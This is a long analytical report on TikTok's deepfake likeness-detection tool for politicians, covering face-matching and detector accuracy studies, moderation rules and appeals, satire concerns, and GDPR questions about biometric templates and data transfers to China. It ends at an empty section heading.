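The stricter rate in the illustration, one false match per 100 million comparisons, is achievable with good photographs. NIST also tests software that searches for one face among many. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best method in 2025 searched 1.6 million mugshots and wrongly reported a match about once in 300 searches, while missing only one true match in 2,000. That is roughly one false match per 480 million comparisons, though the conversion is rough because some search software doesn't compare faces one pair at a time. On shaky, compressed video, the tool would miss more deepfakes if it were held to the same strict rate.

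An average rate also hides large differences between people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches arise mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even in pristine images. Software trained on too few faces from one group may be poor at telling that group's members apart. The Federation reports that, among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

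Those ratios come from comparing strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so they would not apply exactly to TikTok's mix of uploads. Estimates for the smallest groups are also noisy, and the chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is nearer 1.5 to 1. Still, a 67-year-old woman of Ghanaian descent standing for a European parliament could well receive many more false matches than a male colleague from Poland with the same settings. Misses follow a different pattern, and NIST attributes them largely to poor images, such as when a camera under-exposes a dark-skinned face.

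### How well software recognises AI-made video

The first illustration's assumption that TikTok recognises 80% of deepfakes is harder to defend than the 90%. If TikTok recognised only 33%, the share that carried an AI label in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, the tool would list 297 of the 1,000 deepfakes and miss 703. But TikTok may recognise more deepfakes than the labels suggest, so tests of detection models are also useful.

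The most useful test for this purpose used fakes that had circulated online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possibly manipulated during 2024. It came from 88 websites in 52 languages, and TikTok was among the largest sources. Seven people sorted the material into real and fake by tracing originals, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation.

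Detectors that anyone can download did badly on the new material. Chandra and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Three video detectors had AUCs of 96%, 87% and 95% on the collections their developers used, but 63%, 50% and 51% on the new material.

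Commercial detectors were better. The best one for video classified 78% of the videos correctly. It caught 77% of the fakes, and 77% of the videos it flagged were fake. So for every 100 fakes, it missed 23 and wrongly flagged 23 real videos. The overall accuracy implies that there were about 109 real videos for every 100 fakes, so the detector flagged roughly a fifth of the real ones.

A tool with that rate of false alarms would be unusable on a platform where people post enormous numbers of genuine videos every day. TikTok would have to demand stronger evidence before treating a video as AI-made, and would then catch fewer than 77% of fakes like these. But the collection was unusually hard, since people had often submitted videos because they couldn't tell whether they were real. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained analysts would get at least 90% right.

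Some of the detectors' weaknesses matter for politics. After further training on part of the collection, video detectors were still about 17% less accurate when a video mixed real and fake faces, such as a forger could create by altering one candidate in a recording of a real debate. They were about 35% less accurate when the manipulation lay outside the face. Background music, which is common on TikTok, made audio detectors much more likely to miss a fake voice.

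Later work has narrowed the gap between free and commercial detectors more than it has improved the best accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better tuning raised a simple detector's accuracy on the benchmark's images from 63% to 81%, close to the 82% that the best commercial image detector had reached. The review of the field in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits in which commercial tools also fell short on real political deepfakes. It cites another benchmark in which simple reductions in picture quality defeated most freely available detectors.

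Video generators have improved much since 2024. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on clips of one person speaking to the camera, at a podium or in a studio, which a political forger might want to fake. They took 271 real clips and had software describe each one. Seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, then produced 2,420 fakes from the descriptions or, with some generators, from the first frame of the real clip. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound.

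Nine published detectors had AUC scores of 44% to 70%, compared with 76% to 94% on a slightly older collection of face swaps and talking faces. The two detectors that analyse movement across frames did worse on clips from commercial generators than on clips from freely available ones. One scored 34.5% on the commercial clips, which means it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

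These results probably underestimate how well TikTok could detect deepfakes. All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, while a company with TikTok's resources can train on the output of current generators. The test also left out Content Credentials and invisible watermarks, which would identify some of the same clips on upload. But the test does show that a detector can go from excellent to useless when forgers change software, so a good result in November 2026 would not guarantee one during an election the following spring.

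Human review doesn't close the gap. People in the same study recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips. On two other recent deepfake collections, they had recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes. An enrolled politician has an advantage over those viewers because she knows whether she gave the speech, though a volunteer checking her dashboard may not know.

A 28% miss rate looks fairly optimistic for deepfakes in general. The tool may do better on fakes from mainstream apps with their marks intact, but it could plausibly miss more than half of those that a forger makes with software that adds no marks and then re-records.

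### Detectors that learn one person

Researchers have also built detectors for particular people, because there are hours of genuine footage of a president or party leader to learn from. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), by Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues, proposes software that tracks how the head tilts and turns and how parts of the face move, such as a brow lifting or a lip corner pulling back. It learns from real recordings which movements tend to go together when that person talks. These patterns can help expose a deepfake because a forger can copy a politician's face perfectly and still animate it with an actor's habits.

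Face matching, by contrast, largely ignores expression and movement. When it is used to search for deepfakes, a close match puts a video on the list, whereas in a detector built for one person, a close match to real recordings of that person suggests that the video is genuine.

According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), models of this kind, trained on about an hour of video, could tell the real person from impersonators, deepfakes, and deepfakes driven by impersonators. They still needed work to handle unusual camera angles and to use gestures, posture and speech. In *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), Boháček and Farid modeled how the Ukrainian president moves his face and body, including his gestures.

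An hour of suitable footage is easy to find for a president but difficult for a first-time candidate. Newer methods need less footage of the person because they first learn from thousands of other people. For *CUPID*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on real videos, so it isn't tuned to any particular forgery method. The software unwraps each face into a flat map, in which each facial feature always occupies the same place, and compares it with maps from a few genuine videos of the person. This comparison uses fine facial appearance, not movement. On one test collection, going from one reference video to ten raised the AUC by 11 points, and by more than 13 when the videos were heavily compressed. If TikTok holds only a single selfie, it is at the weak end of that range.

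CUPID has a large gap in its coverage of political deepfakes. Affatato and colleagues left lip-sync fakes, such as a genuine speech altered to include new words, out of their tests because these fakes mainly alter the mouth and keep the rest of the real face.

A method that links speech to movement has a better chance there. Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), in *ExposeAnyone*, trained a model on 445 hours of video to work out facial movements from the sound of speech. They then add a small personal component, trained on real videos of one individual. To check a clip, the software scrambles its facial movements with noise and measures how badly the model recovers them from the sound, with and without the personal component:

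score = error with the personal component / error without it

Suppose the prediction error for a genuine clip is 0.8 with knowledge of how the person talks and 1.0 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 0.8, which is below 1 because the knowledge helped. For a fake with errors of 1.1 and 1.0, the score is 1.1 because the knowledge made the prediction worse. The division adjusts for the fact that some sentences are harder to predict than others, whoever is speaking.

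ExposeAnyone reached an average AUC of 95% on four established datasets and about 94% on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 generator, where earlier detectors did poorly. Severe compression lowered its score by only 2 points, compared with almost 37 for a leading conventional detector. The Sora 2 result is promising, but the test covered just three people and needs repeating on a wider range of faces, languages and speaking styles.

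The approaches fail on different videos, which is an argument for combining them.

| Video | Face matching | General AI detector | Detector for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, facing the camera | Likely match | May catch it, less reliably if the method is new | Should notice foreign movements or facial detail |
| Real speech with new words and redrawn lips | Likely match | May overlook a change around the mouth | Speech-and-movement models may catch it; CUPID is not designed to |
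| Fully generated speech | Match if the likeness is close enough | Weak on new generators it has not trained on | Good early results on Sora 2 |
| Cloned voice over pictures of a building | No face to match | Needs an audio detector | Needs a model of the voice |
| Genuine interview | Likely match | Sometimes flags it wrongly | Should accept it |

TikTok could add a personal detector as a second check on videos that already match an enrolled face, so that it wouldn't have to run the slower software on every upload. Nothing in TikTok's announcement or the press coverage suggests that it does this. ExposeAnyone stores 528,384 numbers per person, about a thousand times as many as a large face template, but the file is still small. An identity check with one selfie would not supply enough footage, so TikTok would have to use the politician's own posts or ask for recordings.

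### Why genuine clips can appear among the alerts

Real footage also matches an enrolled face, so YouTube warns users of its comparable tool that the results may show their unaltered faces, for example in short clips of their own videos that other channels have uploaded. It also warns that the tool may miss altered videos.

If TikTok searches only AI videos, the tool should list fewer genuine clips of a public figure, but some could still get through. A detection model may mistake a badly compressed interview for a synthetic one. Other clips could get through because the AI label applies to the whole video, while the face match may come from a few seconds of it. For example, a user may add an AI-generated narrator to a real speech and correctly declare it, or a compilation may include genuine footage of a politician and a deepfake of somebody else.

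For a famous politician, genuine clips wrongly flagged as AI-made could outnumber the deepfakes, because there is so much real footage of her. In another invented example, a minister appears in 2,000 genuine clips and 20 deepfakes in a month. If TikTok wrongly flags 1% of the genuine clips as AI-made and matches her face in 90% of those, she gets 18 alerts about real footage. At the rates in the first illustration, she also gets roughly 14 alerts about deepfakes. If TikTok flagged a fifth of the genuine clips, as the best commercial detector did in the 2024 collection, she would get 360 alerts about real footage.

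A backbench candidate who is rarely on television would see few genuine clips of herself, so most of her unwanted alerts would show strangers, which she could dismiss at a glance. The minister's staff would need more time, because an interview with one altered sentence looks much like the original, and someone has to find the original and compare the two.

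## What happens after a public figure reports a video?

When a politician's staff find a fake on the dashboard, they can report it from there, and TikTok decides what to do with it. TikTok has explained this stage in far less detail than enrolment. If it treats these reports much like any others, many of the missing details can be found in its general rules and its statements to legislators and regulators about moderation.

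### From report to decision

According to Kitson, the reports go to TikTok's security staff. The Trust and Safety department presumably decides the outcome. TikTok (2026) wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that this department alone decides what the platform permits and how to enforce it. Its head, Sandeep Grover, reports to the chief executive, Shou Chew. The government relations staff who deal with politicians should therefore have no formal say in whether a politician's report succeeds.

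A person may not read every report. In a report covering Singapore, TikTok said that software reviews each video first and that human moderators consider context the software may miss. By August 2025, automation was taking down over 85% of the content TikTok removed, according to TikTok (2025). Press descriptions of the new tool mention staff who investigate, which implies human review, but TikTok does not appear to have promised it for each report.

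A reviewer has to decide whether the video misrepresents the politician and, if so, whether it breaks a rule. Her denial is useful evidence, but she might have reasons to disown a genuine recording. TikTok can ask for outside help with such cases. CP24 reported that TikTok pays AFP and more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations to verify videos in several countries. TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* lists misleading AI-generated content as a subject its misinformation policies cover.

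TikTok's general moderation rules allow several outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect on the video | When it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody can watch it on TikTok | It breaks a ban |
| AI label | It stays up with a notice | It is realistic and undeclared, but harmless |
| Reduced distribution | It stays up, but TikTok stops recommending it in the For You feed | It makes an unverified claim about an election |
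| Age restriction | Only adults can watch it | It is unsuitable for minors, which is rarely the problem with a political deepfake |
| No action | None | It is permitted satire, genuine footage or a video of somebody else |

Reduced distribution can also be a temporary step during review. Under the 2024 rules, TikTok could keep a video out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, while fact-checkers examined it. This step might matter more than the final decision to a candidate in the last week of a campaign, because most of the damage could happen before that decision.

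Removing one upload does not necessarily remove its copies. TikTok's automatic search for similar clips may miss an edited version, which would then need a new report. If an account poses as the public figure, TikTok can ban it for impersonation.

Creators can appeal when TikTok removes or restricts their videos, and TikTok reported in August 2025 that appeal rates had stayed steady as it automated more of its moderation. It has explained less about what a politician can do inside the tool if staff reject her report. EU law gives both the creator and the person who reported the video ways to challenge a decision, regardless of what options the tool provides.

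TikTok does not appear to have published a timetable for any of these steps, so a campaign doesn't know how soon someone will open its report, when to expect a decision or how long an appeal will take. It is also unclear whether TikTok reviews reports from the dashboard before those from ordinary users.

### TikTok's rules on AI videos of public figures

New Community Guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, replacing a version from September 2025, according to the notice recorded in Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026). The update seems to have kept the main AI rule. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a machine-written summary, describes a requirement to label realistic AI content and a ban on AI content that misleads on matters of public importance or harms individuals. The 2025 version contained both.

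*TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) explains that the duty to label also covers media edited without AI to show someone saying or doing something they didn't. Cloned voices, swapped faces and altered speech need a label, while cropping, colour correction and everyday filters do not. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to prove that a forger used AI, which makes the task easier than the detection software's.

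The larger change came in 2025, when TikTok replaced a specific ban with a general one. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024) prohibited misleading AI or edited media that falsely showed a public figure in any of these situations:

- suffering degradation or harassment, or engaging in criminal or antisocial behaviour
- taking a position on a political issue, a commercial product or a matter of public importance, such as an election
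- receiving a political endorsement or condemnation

That version of TikTok's rules defined public figures as adults with a significant public role, including politicians, officials, business leaders and celebrities. It banned the use of a private adult's likeness if TikTok learned that the person had not given permission. For public figures, the content also had to be misleading. A politician who reports every AI video she did not approve will therefore probably have some reports refused, even though TikTok presents the tool as a way to find content made without consent.

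The press disagreed about the 2025 wording, which prohibits content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals". MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* read it as a broader ban. BusinessGhana's *TikTok's new guidelines add subtle changes* noted that TikTok had removed the reference to endorsements and asked whether this was to allow celebrity-approved AI-generated endorsements.

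The new wording is broader in some cases and vaguer in others. A fake video of a candidate withdrawing from a race clearly misleads people about a matter of public importance, though it does not fit neatly into the 2024 list. The 2024 list covered a fake video of a mayor praising a brand of toothpaste, but under the new wording someone has to argue that the video harms the mayor or the people who buy the toothpaste.

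TikTok's undated general page on AI content still prohibits false endorsements, as do the advertising rules in its *Misleading and false content*. The examples in the 2024 list are probably still a fair guide to what TikTok considers misleading, but a creator could reasonably complain if TikTok enforced a list it had since rewritten.

These rules may not apply in the same form in the United States. TikTok's American joint venture attached its own copy of the guidelines to its April 2026 report to California. It is unclear whether the venture adopted the September update, or which company decides the outcome when a European politician reports a video from an American account.

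### Three invented videos

The Greek member of parliament from the earlier example now finds three AI videos of herself and reports all of them.

In the first, she sits at her desk and urges her supporters to vote for a rival party. The scene looks real, and nothing in the caption suggests otherwise. The 2024 rules explicitly banned videos like this, which falsely show a public figure taking a position on an election. Under the current wording, it misleads voters about a matter of public importance, so TikTok should remove it rather than just label it as AI-generated.

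In the second, her face appears on a marble statue that grumbles about pigeons and then about her pension policy. TikTok should leave this video up. The 2024 rules expressly allowed a spoof about a politician, and nobody could mistake a talking statue for a real event. The video may not need a label, since the labeling requirement covers realistic scenes and people. If the creator had used a lifelike office instead of a statue, the video would need a label but could still be an acceptable joke.

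The third video shows her admitting to a journalist that she took bribes. It is entirely realistic, and its creator has turned on the AI label. TikTok should remove it. Under TikTok's guidelines, labelled content can still be harmful, though a reviewer could easily mistake the label for full compliance. The 2024 list included false depictions of public figures committing crimes. A fake confession to bribery comes very close to that, and it also fits both parts of the current ban.

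There is good reason to remove the confession even though it is labeled, because viewers can see from the label that someone used AI but not which part is false. They could assume that AI supplied the background or cleaned up the sound. The label also may not stay with the clip when someone reposts it.

The creator might reply that the confession is satire. That would be more convincing if the video contained something absurd, such as a bribe paid in feta, or if the caption made clear that it was a joke. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to guess what the creator intended, and most viewers would see only a politician confessing.

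### Could politicians use the tool to suppress satire?

Likeness Detection gives people in power an efficient way to find AI videos that mock them. A minister's staff could report every one, whether or not the complaints were accurate, and see which ones TikTok removes. Even if the reports failed, they could discourage a satirist who has to keep checking whether the videos are still online.

TikTok's main safeguard is that a politician who reports a video is only asking for a decision, like any other user. Its rules also allow some mockery. The overview of the 2025 guidelines, which ConductAtlas (2026) preserved, permits critical commentary about political figures unless it crosses into severe harm. TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024) lists exceptions under which TikTok may keep content that would otherwise break its rules, including satire, art, documentary, educational, scientific and medical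 material, and speech that counters harmful views. The 2025 guidelines retained a section on such exceptions. YouTube makes a similar commitment to parody and satire in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*.

The safeguards depend heavily on the reviewer because the exceptions are discretionary. A reviewer who doesn't follow Greek politics may not understand a joke about a Greek minister. The 2024 ban on showing public figures "being degraded" is also a problem for satire, which is often meant to humiliate its target. A hurried reviewer could find a rule to justify removing almost any cruel joke.

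Appeals can correct mistakes, but often too late. A parody of Tuesday's debate has lost most of its audience by the following week, even if TikTok restores it. Wrongly leaving up a fake confession for several days before an election can do more damage than wrongly removing a joke. Some caution in the politician's favour is therefore defensible for realistic videos, though it is much harder to defend for the statue.

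The risk of censorship seems real but manageable. TikTok could make it easier to judge by publishing how many reports politicians send through the tool, how many videos it removes as a result and how many it restores on appeal. If ministers in one country sent thousands of reports and TikTok rejected nearly all of them, outsiders would have good reason to investigate. TikTok does not appear to have announced these figures.

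### Who should have to find the deepfakes?

A politician who enrols takes on work that TikTok might otherwise have to do. She or her staff must watch the videos, some of which may be sexual or threatening, and report them one by one. TikTok profits from the attention videos attract, so it seems unfair to leave the victim to look for the harmful ones.

TikTok can reply that it finds nearly all violating content itself. Its figures for this are usually around 99%, but they measure different things.

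| Period | What TikTok counted | Share removed before a user report |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | All content removed for breaking the guidelines | 98.2% |
| August 2025 statement | Content removed for breaking the guidelines, perhaps only the part that automation removed | 99% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Videos removed as misinformation | 99.2% |

None of these figures is specific to AI content. The misinformation figure is the closest, but it may not include every deepfake that TikTok removes, because the guidelines cover AI content under a separate heading.

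The percentage is also easy to misread. In written evidence to the British parliament, TikTok defined a proactive removal as one where its own teams detected the content without a user report. The calculation is:

proactive rate = removals before any report / all removals

TikTok's proactive rate doesn't include violating videos that it never removes. For example, users might post 1,000 deepfakes that break the rules, of which TikTok removes 496 on its own and another 4 after reports. Its proactive rate would be 496 / 500, or 99.2%, even though half of the deepfakes would still be online.

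If Likeness Detection works, it could lower this percentage. In the same example, suppose enrolled politicians find another 200 of the deepfakes and TikTok removes them. Total removals rise from 500 to 700, but if TikTok counts dashboard reports as user reports, the proactive rate falls to 496 / 700, or about 71%. A company that judged itself by this rate would have little incentive to promote the tool.

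TikTok appears to have removed misinformation quickly and on a large scale in late 2025. It took down about 2.8 million misinformation videos worldwide that quarter, 93.7% of them within 24 hours and 93% before anyone had watched them, up from 87.8% and 80.1% a year earlier. At least one person saw each of the remaining 7%, or roughly 196,000 videos. A video with one view counts the same as a video with five million, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many people were misled.

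TikTok's reply therefore only partly answers the objection. The company clearly removes many deepfakes without help from victims, but any deepfake on a politician's dashboard is one it had not yet removed. The politician also has to do some of the work herself, because she may be the only person who knows whether she made a particular remark in private.

TikTok could still take on more of the work, for example by sending the fastest-spreading matches straight to a reviewer without waiting for the politician to log in. The announcement doesn't indicate that it does.

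### Review capacity and speed

TikTok introduced the tool while reducing its moderation workforce. CP24 reported that in 2025 TikTok said better technology would let it cut moderation jobs and locations worldwide. When British legislators questioned the cuts, LBC reported, TikTok replied that AI, outside specialists and more localised teams would improve the "efficacy of moderation". A TikTok executive told the legislators the company would keep "many thousands" of trust and safety professionals. TikTok put its 2025 trust and safety spending at $2 billion.

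The volume of reports from politicians is unlikely to overwhelm TikTok. It removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025. If automation took down 85% of them, people removed about 26 million, or roughly 286,000 a day. A thousand enrolled politicians who each reported ten videos a day would add 10,000 cases a day, about 3.5% of that number. The comparison is rough, because the 85% figure is older and covers all content, and moderators also review videos they leave up.

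Finding the right reviewer quickly is likely to be harder. Reviewing the fake confession takes someone who understands Greek, knows enough about the country's politics to recognise a joke, and is available on the Saturday night before a vote. Global budget or headcount figures can't show whether TikTok has such a reviewer. Outside specialists might help, but they could also add a handover before the decision.

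A campaign needs to know how long TikTok takes to decide what to do about a reported deepfake, including when it decides to do nothing. TikTok's 24-hour figure doesn't measure this either. The 24 hours seem to start when a user posts the video, and nearly all the removals counted happened without a report.

An outside audit of X shows why the outcomes of reports need to be measured separately. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X for *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

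The audit covered a different platform and a different kind of deepfake, so we can't use it to predict TikTok's response times. But it suggests that the choice of reporting form can matter more than how harmful the image is. If a forger has altered footage that a politician's party owns, the party could send TikTok a copyright report as well as using the dashboard. The party would probably have no copyright claim over a scene that AI generated from scratch.

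## What happens to the face data?

To search for a politician, TikTok's tool must hold some data about her and process other people's faces to rule them out. TikTok says it does not keep the identity document, but it has published very little about how long it keeps anything else.

### What TikTok has promised

| Data | Who holds it | Stated purpose | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Jumio in the US test, an unnamed company in the worldwide version | Proving identity | TikTok does not keep it; no period given for the checking company |
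| Live selfie | The checking company and probably TikTok | Proving identity and searching for matches | None |
| Face template | Presumably TikTok | Finding matches and possible unauthorised uses | None |
| Other people's faces in scanned videos | Presumably TikTok | None | None |

Most of these statements come from Zachary Kizer, the TikTok US spokesperson who confirmed the American test. According to Net Influencer, Kizer said that TikTok does not retain identity documents and uses facial information "only for likeness matching" and to help identify possible unauthorised uses. That rules out using an enrolled person's selfie to target adverts or train a video generator, but it sets no time limit and doesn't bind Jumio.

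Kizer also spoke for the American business, but a Greek politician would deal with a different company. According to נהרי's report from the London forum, the promise about identity documents also covers the worldwide version. The promise about facial information does not appear again in any report from November.

Identity-checking companies often keep records for a while so that clients can investigate fraud. If Jumio or its European counterpart works only on TikTok's instructions, EU law requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends. If it also uses the pictures for its own purposes, such as improving its fraud detection, it needs its own legal justification. TikTok has not said which arrangement applies.

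TikTok has to keep some form of face template for as long as a person is enrolled. The more important questions are whether it deletes the template promptly when she leaves and whether copies remain in backups.

TikTok's American privacy policy is much broader than Kizer's statement. According to the wording ConductAtlas recorded, TikTok may collect "faceprints and voiceprints" from what users post, and will ask permission where the law requires it. The policy and the statement are compatible if Kizer meant only the data of enrolled people, but then the statement doesn't protect anyone else in a video. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection* described similar criticism of YouTube over the gap between its promises about its tool and Google's general privacy policy.

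A European politician can get better answers before she enrols. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company that collects personal data to tell people why it wants the data, who will receive it, and how long the company will keep it or how it will decide that. The company must also disclose any transfer outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If TikTok's enrolment screens don't cover these points, she has good reason to ask about them before continuing.

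### Consent under Article 9

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Article 9 also prohibits companies from processing especially sensitive data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Such data includes health records, political opinions and "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

The GDPR defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. An ordinary photograph doesn't automatically meet this definition, and a recording of a politician on TikTok's servers usually doesn't either. But the template that software computes from her face is biometric data when TikTok uses it to find her.

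For enrolled people, the obvious exception is explicit consent. The politician must know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw later. Her consent is probably valid, since she can still report deepfakes by hand if she declines. It would cover only the purposes TikTok described to her, so TikTok would need fresh consent to use her template for anything else. TikTok seems to have anticipated the issue, because the onboarding text in the US test warned creators that their face data might count as biometric under applicable law.

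TikTok's main privacy regulator in the EU is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The commission has already acted against Ireland's welfare department for holding face templates without an adequate legal basis. *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025) describes the commission's four-year examination of how the department used facial matching to register people for a public services card. The commission fined the department €550,000 and gave it nine months to find a valid legal basis or stop, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Preventing welfare fraud is a respectable aim, but it did not give the department an adequate legal basis, and finding deepfakes is unlikely to be enough by itself either.

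### People who never enrolled

Suppose a forger takes real footage of a politician speaking at a campaign rally, with forty supporters visible behind her, and alters what she says. To find her, the detection tool may have to process all of their faces too. The supporters have not agreed to this, the uploader can't consent for them, and most will never know about it.

AI videos also contain many faces that a model invented, which are not personal data because they belong to no real person. But the software cannot exclude these faces before it measures them, and edited videos contain many real people.

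TikTok has not published a legal argument for scanning these faces. Its best argument probably rests on the word "purpose" in Article 9. The system checks only whether a face belongs to an enrolled person. If it doesn't, TikTok doesn't learn whose face it is and doesn't want to. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for technology companies, made a similar argument when EU regulators were drafting guidance on video cameras. It wanted the stricter rules to apply only to data that clearly meets the GDPR's definition of biometric data.

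TikTok could add that the intrusion is very brief, as Meta does about its search for scam adverts that misuse celebrities' faces. Meta told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that it immediately deletes any facial data taken from an advert, whether or not it finds a match. Meta acknowledges in *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* that it may "incidentally and temporarily" process other people's images, but says it doesn't store this data. However, Meta described comparing faces only in adverts that its systems already suspected of being scams, whereas TikTok appears to search AI videos in general.

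The opposing argument is that the software processes the stranger's face exactly as it processes the politician's until the last step. It computes a template that could identify him, then uses it to distinguish him from everyone enrolled. Deleting the template afterwards limits the harm, but the processing has already happened.

European regulators have taken this second view in a very similar case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered a hotel whose cameras recognise VIP guests who have all agreed to it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*, the system is unlawful unless every other guest it scans has also consented. The law firm Hunton concluded more generally in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices* that businesses using biometric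 recognition in video surveillance will mostly need explicit consent from everyone involved.

A British court reached a similar conclusion about police cameras in 2019, in a case that the campaigner Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. The cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and the system almost immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone who didn't match. The High Court held that the police were still doing sensitive biometric processing on everyone scanned, because they could find the people on the list only by processing the others. The court applied British rules for police, which use a definition close to the GDPR's.

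The main question is whether to judge the purpose separately for each face or for the search as a whole. Nobody is trying to identify the individual supporters at the rally, but the search as a whole exists to identify particular people and has to process everybody's face to do it. The hotel example and the British ruling both favour judging the search as a whole, so a European regulator would more likely take that view. Neither is conclusive. EDPB guidelines are not binding law, and a hotel lobby differs from a platform where people publish videos for strangers to watch.

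If Article 9 does apply to the supporters, TikTok needs an exception for them, and none fits well:

- It cannot realistically obtain explicit consent from everyone who appears in an upload.
- An exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" might help with someone who posts a video of himself, but hardly with someone another person filmed. Even the first man published his face and not a template of it.
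- An exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. TikTok does not appear to have named a law that would serve.

This would be an odd result, since measuring a bystander's face for a fraction of a second does far less harm than an undetected deepfake can do to a candidate. One reasonable compromise would let platforms run the comparison if they immediately deleted every template that did not match and never used it for anything else. But immediate deletion would make it harder to search old videos for newly enrolled people. Legislators would also be better placed than TikTok to make this compromise.

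The Irish regulator might be pragmatic, judging by its dealings with Meta. McCann FitzGerald reported that Meta approached the regulator about its opt-in face recognition, and that the talks led to clearer information about which images Meta processes and how long it keeps the templates. Meta later launched the feature in the EU. A company executive complained that Europe's regulatory system had delayed it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta introducing service to protect public figures from fake ads* (2025). The regulator did not rule in those talks that scanning bystanders is lawful.

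No data protection authority or parliament appears to have commented publicly on TikTok's tool by early December 2026. The tool has only a handful of known users, so there may have been little to prompt a complaint. TikTok may also have consulted the Irish regulator privately, as Meta did. The GDPR requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts high-risk processing, and large-scale biometric searching would almost certainly qualify. Publishing even a summary of that assessment would answer many open questions about retention and bystanders.

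### The Irish decision on transfers to China

Ireland's regulator has also ruled on where TikTok sends Europeans' data. It began its inquiry in September 2021 (*TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, Mulcahy, 2025). TikTok stored EEA users' data in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia, but let staff of ByteDance companies in China open it remotely, according to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers*. Under the GDPR, remote access counts as a transfer even if no file moves to a Chinese server.

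In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million over its data transfers to China and gave it six months to comply or have the transfers suspended. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data had protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. The regulator also found that TikTok's 2021 privacy policy had not told users that their data could go to China.

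TikTok appealed, and the courts put the suspension on hold while they heard the case. In June 2026, the High Court upheld both findings of infringement, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. TikTok had argued that it only needed to satisfy itself that the data was safe. The court held that a regulator may examine the company's assessment and find a breach if that assessment has gaps, without doing its own study of Chinese law.

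On that reasoning, the case established that TikTok had not shown the data was adequately protected from the Chinese state, but not that Chinese authorities had obtained any of it.

TikTok did better on the remedy. The court found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's data security programme for Europe, did not justify a different response. The court cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider, so the transfers can continue in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). At the end of June, the regulator expected to decide on fresh sanctions "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). The regulator does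 not appear to have announced a decision since.

Stanciuc wrote that the €530 million fine stood, but McCann FitzGerald wrote that the court had upheld the power to fine and left the amount to a later judgment. The court delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026).

A second inquiry may matter more for trust. McCurry's *TikTok fined €530 million by Ireland's watchdog* reported that throughout the first inquiry, TikTok denied storing Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the regulator that a limited amount had been stored there. The regulator opened a new investigation that July and inspected TikTok's offices. Even if the earlier denials were honest, TikTok did not fully know where its data was.

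TikTok replied in 2025 that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data and had never given them any. It also argued that the decision concerned a period before Project Clover, which added European data storage, tighter access controls and outside monitoring. On 19 November 2026, the day of the London forum, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two countries wanted TikTok's EU business moved to European owners because the Chinese state might be able to access its data. TikTok said the plan had no merit.

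### Should this put a politician off?

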